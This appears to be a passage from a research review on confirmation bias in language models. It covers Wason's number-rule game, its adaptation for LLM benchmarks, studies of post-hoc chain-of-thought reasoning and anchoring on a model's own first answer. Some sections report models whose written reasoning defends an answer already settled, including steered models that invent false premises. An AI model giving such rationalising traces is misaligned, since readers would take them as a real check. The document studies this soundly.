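Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of incompatible triples by the number of compatible ones to get the *I:C ratio*. A lower ratio is read as more confirmation bias. Up to the first announcement, the ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 tried no incompatible triples. The students who were wrong also announced a rule sooner, after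 3.7 triples on average, compared with eight for those who were right.

### The same game for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues replaced Wason's single rule with ten sets of four rules. All four rules in a set fit the same starting triple, so the model can't tell from that triple which one is the target. For example, −61, −71, −91 fits "all end with 1", "the third number is the smallest", "all negative" and "descending". The test used four of these sets, with five starting triples per set. Each rule was the target once for each triple in its set, which makes 80 games per model.

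In each round, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple, and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule, but not whether the guess is right. A game lasts 45 rounds and counts as a success if any guess is right. One language model judges whether a guess matches the rule. Another translates the guess into a short program that checks whether the proposed triple fits the guess. Human checkers agreed with at least 98.5% of the judgments of each kind.

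If *Iₑ* and *Cₑ* are the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in game *e*, up to the first correct guess, then

I:C = (sum of Iₑ over all games) / (sum of Cₑ over all games)

The "eleven models" are eight distinct ones, three of which played both with and without a reasoning trace. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. These are the results with an ordinary prompt:

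| Model | Success | Right on first guess | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 8% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| **Without reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
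| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |

Every ratio is below 1, so every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its own guess. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.25 means it proposed one incompatible triple for every four compatible ones. GPT-4o solved nine games, all on the first guess, before testing anything. In the other 71 games it proposed more than 3,000 triples and never found the rule.

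GPT-4o's ratio isn't comparable to the 0.24 of Wason's unsuccessful students, even though the two numbers are almost the same. Wason averaged each person's ratio, while Jhaveri and colleagues pooled all the tests. For example, if one player makes four incompatible tests and one compatible one, and another makes five compatible tests, their average ratio is 2, but their pooled ratio is 4/6, or 0.67. Wason also compared each stated reason with all the triples that came after it, not just the next one.

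### Does the ratio predict success?

Jhaveri and colleagues found that higher I:C ratios correlated with higher success. The correlation was statistically significant both with and without reasoning, and stronger with reasoning. This doesn't prove that incompatible tests caused the success, since a more capable model might both choose better tests and draw better conclusions from the answers.

They also considered whether some models did well only because the hidden rules were ones those models tended to guess anyway. To check, they gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them that all the rules were equally likely. The correlation remained but was modest (0.341, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order). In this easier version, a prompt that encouraged opposite examples raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%.

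*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a separate benchmark, supports the link. In 1,200 rule-discovery games, it measured bias as the share of tests that were compatible, or "positive", and found that a higher share strongly predicted failure. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.25 would be 80% on that scale. The program that answered the players' tests sometimes made mistakes, but its error rate hardly affected the results.

### Reasoning raised success without raising the ratio

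In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised success from 33% to 41% but also increased confirmation bias. Its I:C ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, or from one incompatible test for every two compatible ones to one for every seven. The ratio also fell in the two smaller Qwen3 models. These results contradict part of the paper's introduction, where Jhaveri and colleagues say that recent models with longer reasoning traces perform much better and show less confirmation bias. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that less confirmation bias doesn't explain the gains from reasoning.

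Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 26 games, but its first guess was already right in 18 of them, so testing helped in at most eight. With reasoning, it solved 33 games, 12 on the first guess and the other 21 after testing. Testing helped much more with reasoning, even though a smaller share of the tests challenged the model's guess than without it.

One possible explanation is that Qwen3-32B considered and rejected other rules in its reasoning, which the ratio doesn't capture because it counts only the triples a model submits. The model wrote about 1,000 tokens per turn with reasoning, compared with about seven without. However, a reasoning trace can also defend a guess the model has already settled on. Another possible explanation is that some of the incompatible tests without reasoning were accidents. A model that guesses "all prime" and immediately writes three numbers might include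 35 by mistake, and the ratio would count that as an attempt to falsify.

The ratio also assumes that the model is actually testing the guess it states. Jhaveri and colleagues checked this by sampling ten new guesses at each of 100 points in Qwen3-8B's games. On average, 82% agreed with the original guess. The stated guess is therefore a fair but noisy summary of what the model would say at that point.

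### When compatible tests are the better choice

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to the way psychologists had interpreted Wason's task. They called the preference for compatible tests a *positive test strategy*, and argued that it is often a good way to find out that you are wrong. Whether it works depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Take someone who guesses "increasing by two":

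| True rule | Relation to the guess | Which tests can refute the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Guess is too narrow | Incompatible only, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | The two overlap | Both: 1, 3, 5 (compatible) or 4, 6, 2 (incompatible) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Guess is too broad | Compatible only, such as 1, 3, 5 |

Wason deliberately chose a rule that put most people in the first row. Outside the laboratory, people usually don't know which row they are in, so Klayman and Ha asked which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis.

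Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 patients, of whom 50 have the disease. Examining someone the hypothesis picks out (the compatible test) has a 50% chance of revealing an error. Examining one of the other 900 has a chance of 50 in 900, or about 6%, so the compatible test is nine times as likely to reveal one.

In general, let p(t) be the share of cases that fit the true rule and p(h) the share that fit the hypothesis. Let z₊ be the chance that a compatible test refutes the hypothesis, and z₋ the chance that an incompatible test does. Then

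z₊ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z₋ × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the hypothesis is about the right size, p(h) and p(t) are both roughly equal to some value p, and the formula becomes

z₊ = z₋ × (1 − p)/p

Compatible tests are a sound strategy when the thing to be explained occurs in fewer than half of cases and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as it should, because they are then more likely to find the error. Klayman and Ha argue that both conditions are common in practice. Rarity alone isn't enough. In Wason's task, only about one triple in six is increasing, but compatible tests still miss the error because "increasing by two" covers far too few triples.

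The better test also depends on which error is worse. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should use a compatible test and check the candidates judged competent. A health authority trying to contain a serious infectious disease should use an incompatible test and look for missed cases among people who tested negative.

Jhaveri and colleagues cite this objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are, such as "at least one odd number", but others are narrow, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". If the hidden rule is "all end with 1" and the model guesses "descending" from −61, −71, −91, then testing 9, 6, 3 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. A low ratio in such a game therefore isn't necessarily a fault. Bias is more evident when the model keeps getting yes and never tries anything else, as GPT-4o's long runs of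 failure suggest it may have done.

### Two prompts borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two methods that had helped people with Wason's task. For *Think-in-Opposites*, they told the model to pick a feature of the example, think of a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether that triple still fits the rule. If it does, the feature probably doesn't matter.

*Dual-Goal* gives the model two rules to find. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the model receives these labels as answers instead of yes and no. In one illustration, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is "all even". With the ordinary prompt, the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal, tests 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6, and keeps its guess. With Dual-Goal, it tests 2, 4, 6 as a possible MED triple, learns that the triple is DAX, and changes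 its guess to "all even".

| Model | Success, Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal | I:C, Opposites | I:C, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 78% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B | 59% | 58% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 58% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
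| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 13% | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 14% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 8% | 0.30 | 0.57 |

According to the abstract, these prompts raised success "from 42% to 56% on average". Those figures match only the results for the six models with reasoning, which averaged 42% with the ordinary prompt, 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. The five models without reasoning averaged 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Across all eleven models, success averaged 32% with the ordinary prompt and 39% over the other two prompts.

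Dual-Goal lowered success most for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, from 33% to 10%. The model also got fewer games right on the first guess, down from 23% to 10%, so the problem began before any testing. It may have struggled to state two rules at once with no space to work them out.

The higher ratios may also overstate how often models look for evidence against their own hypotheses. The Think-in-Opposites prompt ends by telling the model to test triples that "both confirm and contradict" its idea, so a higher ratio partly shows that the model followed instructions. With Dual-Goal, a triple offered as an example of MED contradicts the DAX guess and counts as incompatible, even if the model chose it only to confirm its MED rule. Klayman and Ha describe people doing the same. Subjects given the DAX and MED version looked for positive examples of both rules and solved the task more often, even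 though they weren't trying to refute either one. Success also improved in some cases where the ratio didn't. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% with almost the same ratio, and GPT-4o's rose from 11% to 16% while its ratio fell.

### Training the habit into a model

A prompt has to be written for each task, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the behaviour permanent. They recorded what a "teacher" model wrote whenever it chose a triple in 1,600 training games, which gave 72,000 examples. They then trained a "student" model to produce the same text from the ordinary prompt alone. They included examples from failed games because they wanted to teach the student how to choose tests, not what to guess. All the models here used reasoning.

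| Student | Teacher | Success in number game | I:C in number game | Success in Blicket test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with Opposites | 21% → 35% | 0.15 → 0.31 | 32% → 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary prompt | 21% → 44% | 0.15 → 0.22 | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Opposites | 21% → 59% | 0.15 → 0.38 | 32% → 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with Opposites | 41% → 64% | 0.14 → 0.33 | 57% → 77% |

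In the second row, Qwen3-8B more than doubled its success by copying a larger model that had received no advice about opposites, so part of the gain in the third row comes from having a stronger teacher. The rise from 21% to 35% in the first row just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

### The Blicket test

The last column shows whether the training carried over to a different task, the *Blicket test*, which developmental psychologists invented to study how children work out causes. Some objects are "blickets", and whether a machine turns on depends on which blickets are on it. An "or" rule requires at least one blicket, and an "and" rule requires all of them. Jhaveri and colleagues added a third rule, which requires exactly one, and ran 192 games with four or eight objects. The model had to name both the blickets and the rule.

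Training on the number game helped Qwen3-32B here, but none of the three gains for Qwen3-8B was statistically reliable. Even for Qwen3-32B, a version of the Think-in-Opposites prompt written for this task worked better than training, with 86% success. That prompt raised success by an average of nine percentage points across the five models with reasoning, but made almost no difference to the four models without it.

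The Blicket test also reveals a bias in which rules a model expects, which the I:C ratio can't measure. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, by GX-Chen and colleagues (2025), tested language models that explore the machine through text. According to the summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the models reliably inferred "or" rules but failed on "and" rules. Adults have the same bias, but children seem not to. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) cites earlier work in which children with enough evidence handled both kinds of rule equally well.

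This assumption can make the evidence misleading. Suppose the machine turns on only when two blickets are on it together. Someone who expects an "or" rule might try the objects one at a time, see the machine stay off, and conclude that none of them is a blicket. These tests could have refuted a guess about a single object, but they don't check the assumption that one object is enough.

### Mathematics

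Jhaveri and colleagues also tested the models trained on their own Think-in-Opposites answers with two sets of hard competition problems, AIME 2025 and Beyond AIME. After each wrong answer, the model was told that it was wrong and could try again, up to five times. Training raised Qwen3-8B's final score from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on Beyond AIME. Qwen3-32B improved from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, but those gains could easily be due to chance.

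This is the reverse of the Blicket results, where Qwen3-32B improved reliably and Qwen3-8B didn't. Neither model improved reliably on both new tasks, which makes it harder to claim that training taught a general habit of looking for contrary evidence. The mathematics test also requires less of that habit than Wason's task, in which the student had to think of 1, 4, 9 herself. The researchers told the model that its answer was wrong, so it only had to try something different.

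## Does written-out reasoning test an answer or defend it?

Reasoning helped Qwen3-32B find more of Jhaveri and colleagues' hidden rules, but their count of triples couldn't show what the reasoning trace contributed. The model may work out its answer in the trace, comparing options and dropping those that fail. It may also be doing *post-hoc reasoning*, where the answer is in effect settled before the trace begins and the trace only justifies it. If a model writes 300 words about the bakery owner's oven and then recommends €27,000, the text could look the same whether the model used it to reach the figure or only to justify it.

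Written-out reasoning can do either. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its reasoning, so its activations may already favour an answer, but an intermediate result in the reasoning can still change the final answer.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes the defensive case as "hypothesis lock-in". In this idealised model, a first hypothesis h₀ comes from the question q alone, and each token Rₜ of the trace then has the probability

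P(Rₜ | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁)

Tokens that agree with the initial hypothesis, h₀, are more probable than tokens that contradict it, so the written reasoning rarely departs from it. This explanation assumes that h₀ exists and is hard to abandon, and experiments have to establish both.

### What would tell the two apart?

| Test | If the trace works out the answer | If the trace defends an answer |
|---|---|---|
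| Stop the trace early and demand an answer | Early answers often differ from the final one | Early answers match the final one |
| Remove or alter the trace | The answer changes | The answer stays |
| Read the activations before the trace | They don't reveal the answer | They reveal the answer |

No single row is decisive, because an early answer that survives to the end may have been fairly tested and right. Wrong early answers are more informative, since real testing in the trace should overturn many of them.

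### Strong beliefs and weak beliefs

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for confirmation bias toward a belief of the model's own. They estimated that belief by giving the model a multiple-choice question with no room to reason. Each option's score is the average log-probability of its tokens, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities P(Aᵢ | Q) that add up to 1. The strength of the belief depends on how concentrated those probabilities are across the n options:

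entropy = − [ sum of P(Aᵢ | Q) × log P(Aᵢ | Q) ] / log n

An entropy of 1 means that the model gives every option the same probability, and 0 means that it gives one option all the probability. A model that gives one of five options 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other four has an entropy of 0.29.

They then split the process into two stages, where R is the rationale (the trace) and A is the answer:

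P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The researchers removed each rationale's concluding sentence, asked four stronger models which answer the remaining text supported, and took the majority vote. Most of the analysis uses Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of 1,221 questions about everyday knowledge with five options each.

When Mistral-7B's belief was stronger, its rationale was shorter, contained less explanation of why the other options were wrong, and more often supported the answer the model had given without reasoning. The quality of the rationale also had less effect on the final answer when the model was confident.

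The clearest effect sizes come from an experiment in which Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B read each other's rationales. Wan and colleagues chose questions where the rationale contradicted the reading model's own direct answer, and measured how often that model followed the rationale.

| Reader | Questions | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
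| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | SocialIQA | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B | SocialIQA | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Both models resisted contrary reasoning more when their own belief was strong. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a confident answer may be right more often and the contrary rationale may be wrong. The experiment measured whether the reader followed the rationale, without assessing whether it should have.

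Wan and colleagues also use confirmation bias to explain why reasoning helps on some tasks and not others. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-7B, from 29.1% to 48.0% for Llama3-8B and from 24.4% to 52.8% for OLMo2-7B. On CommonsenseQA, which they consider the most vulnerable to bias, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.0%, but OLMo2-7B's rose from 62.3% to 76.6%, its second-largest gain. They attribute the difference to OLMo2-7B's weaker beliefs. A simpler explanation for the algebra results is that algebra takes several steps. Without reasoning, the models' accuracy on AQuA was close to the 20% that guessing would give, so they had few strong initial beliefs that could bias their reasoning.

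### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their premise was that models sometimes have an answer before they write any reasoning. They tested three hypotheses about such cases:

- A simple probe can read the final answer from the activations before the trace.
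- Pushing the activations along the direction that the probe found changes the answer.
- A model pushed toward a wrong answer will either invent false premises or draw a conclusion that its premises don't support.

To check the premise, they took reasoning traces that had led to correct answers and replaced each one with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed.

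The probe uses the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the trace. Cox and colleagues took 500 training examples and averaged these activations separately for those that ended in "yes" and those that ended in "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, w. The more closely a new example's activations align with w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The AUC is the probability that a random "yes" example scores above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

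| Task: decide whether… | AUC across five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy, no reasoning | Gemma 2 9B accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence contains an anachronism | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| An action is socially acceptable | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| A sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| A conclusion follows from premises | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

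The AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. It was lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. This suggests that the models worked out many of those answers in the trace.

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took correctly answered questions and added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt:

new activations = old activations + α × w

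A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. In every combination, w flipped more answers than the random directions. The gap was largest for the two biggest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of answers flipped by random pushes tended to level off at about half, as expected if a strong enough push leaves the model choosing at random between two options.

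Steering also changed the rationale. Before steering, the model stated a true premise and correctly answered a sports question about Lionel Messi. When Cox and colleagues steered it toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered incorrectly. In another case, the model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

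Many of the flipped answers came with worse reasoning than that. GPT-5-mini classified the traces, and Cox and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 to check how consistent its labels were. It had originally labeled 47 of these as inventing a premise that supported the wrong answer, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both faults. Steering therefore often damaged the reasoning in general. It also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly.

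Even when a probe can read a model's answer before the reasoning trace begins, the trace can still change that answer. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make small edits to correct traces so that they implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, the models then changed between 52% and 78% of their answers.

### The car-wash question

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four answered "walk", although the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car.

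*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested how distance affects seven open models' preference for walking or driving by comparing log P(walk) with log P(drive). At 100 metres, six models gave walking the higher probability in all six phrasings, while gpt-oss-120b gave driving the higher probability in all six. As the distance varied, all seven models' preferences followed much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car.

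Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, put the 100-metre version to Qwen3-8B 210 times, using five system prompts, with reasoning on or off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation in the other six runs. With random sampling, the rate of wrong recommendations was 85% to 100% in every condition, including those with reasoning. In one trace, the model came close to the point when it wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe...", but it didn't pursue the thought and recommended walking.

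Reasoning appeared to help at first. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the rate of wrong recommendations with reasoning on was between 45% and 95%. But Jo read the outputs and found that 31 traces had run out of tokens before giving an answer, and the improvement disappeared when the limit was raised to 4,096 tokens. Nine of the ten correct recommendations still came with reasoning on, so reasoning did occasionally prevent a wrong one.

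These rates count how often the model's first recommendation was to walk, whenever it came, so they don't show that the model chose an answer before reasoning. Jo also tried to score whether the answer came before the reasoning, but excluded that score because it failed validation.

To look for evidence of an earlier commitment, Jo used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. Those 15 included five of the six runs in which the model went on to recommend driving, so reasoning may have overridden an early leaning toward "walk".

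Jo stresses that this evidence is preliminary. By the time of that reading, the model may already have written most of its reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle's reading was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended in a recommendation to walk, and chance could easily produce that difference from the baseline in samples this small. The oracle's readings also depend on how the question is worded. It found "walk" in the recommendation itself in 11 of 16 runs when Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 when Jo asked what answer the model would give.

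In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly recommended driving in all 100 runs with a prompt that imposed a structured reasoning framework called STAR. When the same framework was part of a long production prompt, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one version and 6 of 20 with another. In Jo's experiment, Qwen3-8B recommended walking every time when the prompt combined a role description with a compulsory STAR format. Jo suspects that the format's "Action" slot forces the model to commit early.

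### Wrong answers that settle by the midpoint

A model can also commit to an answer partway through a reasoning trace. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) examined multiple-choice questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong, scoring every option after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace. In 33.8% of the errors, averaged over five sets of questions, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead at every later checkpoint, which they counted as premature commitment.

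About two thirds of the errors therefore settled later. Pan and colleagues give no matching figure for correct answers, which may settle early just as often. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, scoring 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong one. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. The early reasoning introduced the mistake and the rest didn't correct it, which doesn't fit a simple account of reasoning as the defense of a prior belief.

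### When reasoning does change the answer

On hard problems, models can depend heavily on written reasoning to reach a valid answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested four open models on search problems and found that the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points without written reasoning. The no-reasoning condition also fixed the start of the answer and allowed only 48 tokens, which may explain part of the drop.

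*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that difficulty separated the two kinds of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. It compared what probes could decode from the activations with what another language model could infer from the text of the trace. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often decode the final answer from the start, long before the other model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probes' rate of improvement and the other model's was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning on hard questions still looked post-hoc.

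Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift. This suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues did not consistently find the passage and the shift at the same moment.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 2026 model, Gemma 4 26B. They kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the output, cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, and asked the model for an answer each time. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. This sentence came after 13–23% of the trace in Gemma 4 and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

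They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, so the reasoning there clearly mattered. When they changed 20% of the numbers after it, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, but changing half of those numbers changed 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later reasoning has little or no influence is therefore too strong.

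Cox and colleagues' results on gpt-oss-20b also suggest that training a model to reason makes its written reasoning matter more. Their probes worked much worse on this model, except on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. Reasoning models also resisted numeric anchors better than most other models in SynAnchors.

### When an early answer does no harm

Many answers never change during reasoning because they don't need to. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off Qwen3-4B's reasoning traces after each sentence and found that the predicted answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%, so most of the early answers were as good as the final ones.

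Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found the same pattern in eight reasoning models on mathematics. Over 90% of the passages after a first candidate answer confirmed the existing answer, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. In total, the reasoning after the first candidate raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The 90% includes correct answers that the models were right to keep, so it doesn't measure bias.

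*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives a rule for when more reasoning is worthwhile. It defines the *commitment* as the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now, and the *verdict* as the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy only when the commitment is higher than the verdict. If both are 95% on an easy question, further reasoning wastes tokens but doesn't reduce accuracy. If the commitment is 40% and the verdict is 70%, stopping would give up a chance to correct the answer.

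Even when an early answer is harmless, the trace can mislead someone who reads it as a check on that answer. If the model would defend a price to the baker equally well whether or not it was fair, the defence is not evidence that the price is fair, however convincing the reasons sound.

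## Why do models refine a first answer rather than reconsider it, and when do they drop it?

Suppose the bakery owner reads the recommendation to offer €27,000 and types "Take another look." The model could *polish* its answer by keeping the figure and improving the reasons. It could *solve the problem afresh*, estimating the oven's value as if it had not answered yet. Or it could *correct a located error*. For example, if one of its comparison prices was for a new oven, it could remove that price and recalculate.

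Polishing an answer, attempting it afresh and correcting a located error can all produce an equally confident second message, but they affect accuracy differently. Polishing leaves a wrong figure wrong. A fresh attempt makes some wrong answers right, but also some right answers wrong. Correcting a located error should change only wrong answers. A prompt such as "Take another look" gives the model no new information, so this is *self-revision*, and any improvement has to come from the model itself.

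The €27,000 is now a self-generated anchor. How strongly it holds depends on who appears to have written it and on whether anyone objects.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

Nobody can ask a person a question and then erase the memory of having answered. With a language model this is easy, because the researcher decides what is in the context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this to measure how a model's first answer affects its second. Each trial had four steps:

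1. The model answers a question with two options, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers record its choice and the probability it gave each option.
2. A second prompt repeats the question. In the *shown* condition, the model's first answer appears with it. In the *hidden* condition, "xx" appears instead.
3. The same prompt reports advice from another language model and states that adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser gives the same answer, the opposite answer, or "xx", which is no advice at all.
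4. The model gives its final answer.

The researchers invented the adviser, including its answers and accuracy, so that they could test every combination. Their main model, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations. They counted a change of mind whenever the final answer differed from the first, even if the model wasn't shown the first.

| Advice | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer shown |
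|---|---|---|
| Opposite answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Same answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12%, which follows from the other figures in its column, is how often a fresh attempt gave a different answer when the model had no new information. When the model could see its first answer, this variation disappeared.

Someone who is 80% sure of an answer should give it every time until new evidence arrives, so keeping an answer is not in itself a sign of bias. Kumaran and colleagues found better evidence in the model's confidence, which they took from its probabilities for the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. With no advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was almost exactly right when that answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high when it was shown, although showing it added only the model's own words to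 the prompt. This is *choice-supportive bias*, in which seeing that one has given an answer is enough to raise one's confidence in it.

The name comes from research on people. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first made a two-way judgment about the direction of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily toward the side they had already chosen.

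### What the advice should have done

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's response to advice with Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. If b is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of picking a. If a is right, it had a 70% chance. The model's confidence in b should therefore become

P(b | adviser picks a) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

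The ideal response is to keep b but be less sure of it. If the adviser had picked b instead, confidence should have risen to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. Disagreement should therefore lower confidence by 17 points, while agreement should raise it by only 10, so reacting more strongly to disagreement than to agreement isn't always a bias.

When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, and supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. At the 2.58 ratio, confidence in b in the example would fall by 43 points to 37%, and the model would switch to a. The ratio is an average over many questions and levels of accuracy, so individual cases will differ.

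The points at which the model switched answers show the same pattern. With two options, the model should ideally keep its answer if its confidence in that answer is higher than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Keep the answer above this confidence (ideal) | Gemma 3 12B usually kept it above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right half the time on a two-way question carries no information, and the prompt told the model that 50% was random chance, so the advice should have had no effect. Yet the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. Ordinary variation between attempts can't explain this, because a model that is 75% confident in one answer should pick the other in no more than about a quarter of fresh attempts.

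Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model showed no confirmation bias in this experiment, since it barely overweighted advice that agreed with it. That conclusion holds only for the condition in which the model's first answer was hidden from it. When the answer was visible, the model's confidence was already so close to 100% that supporting advice could barely raise it.

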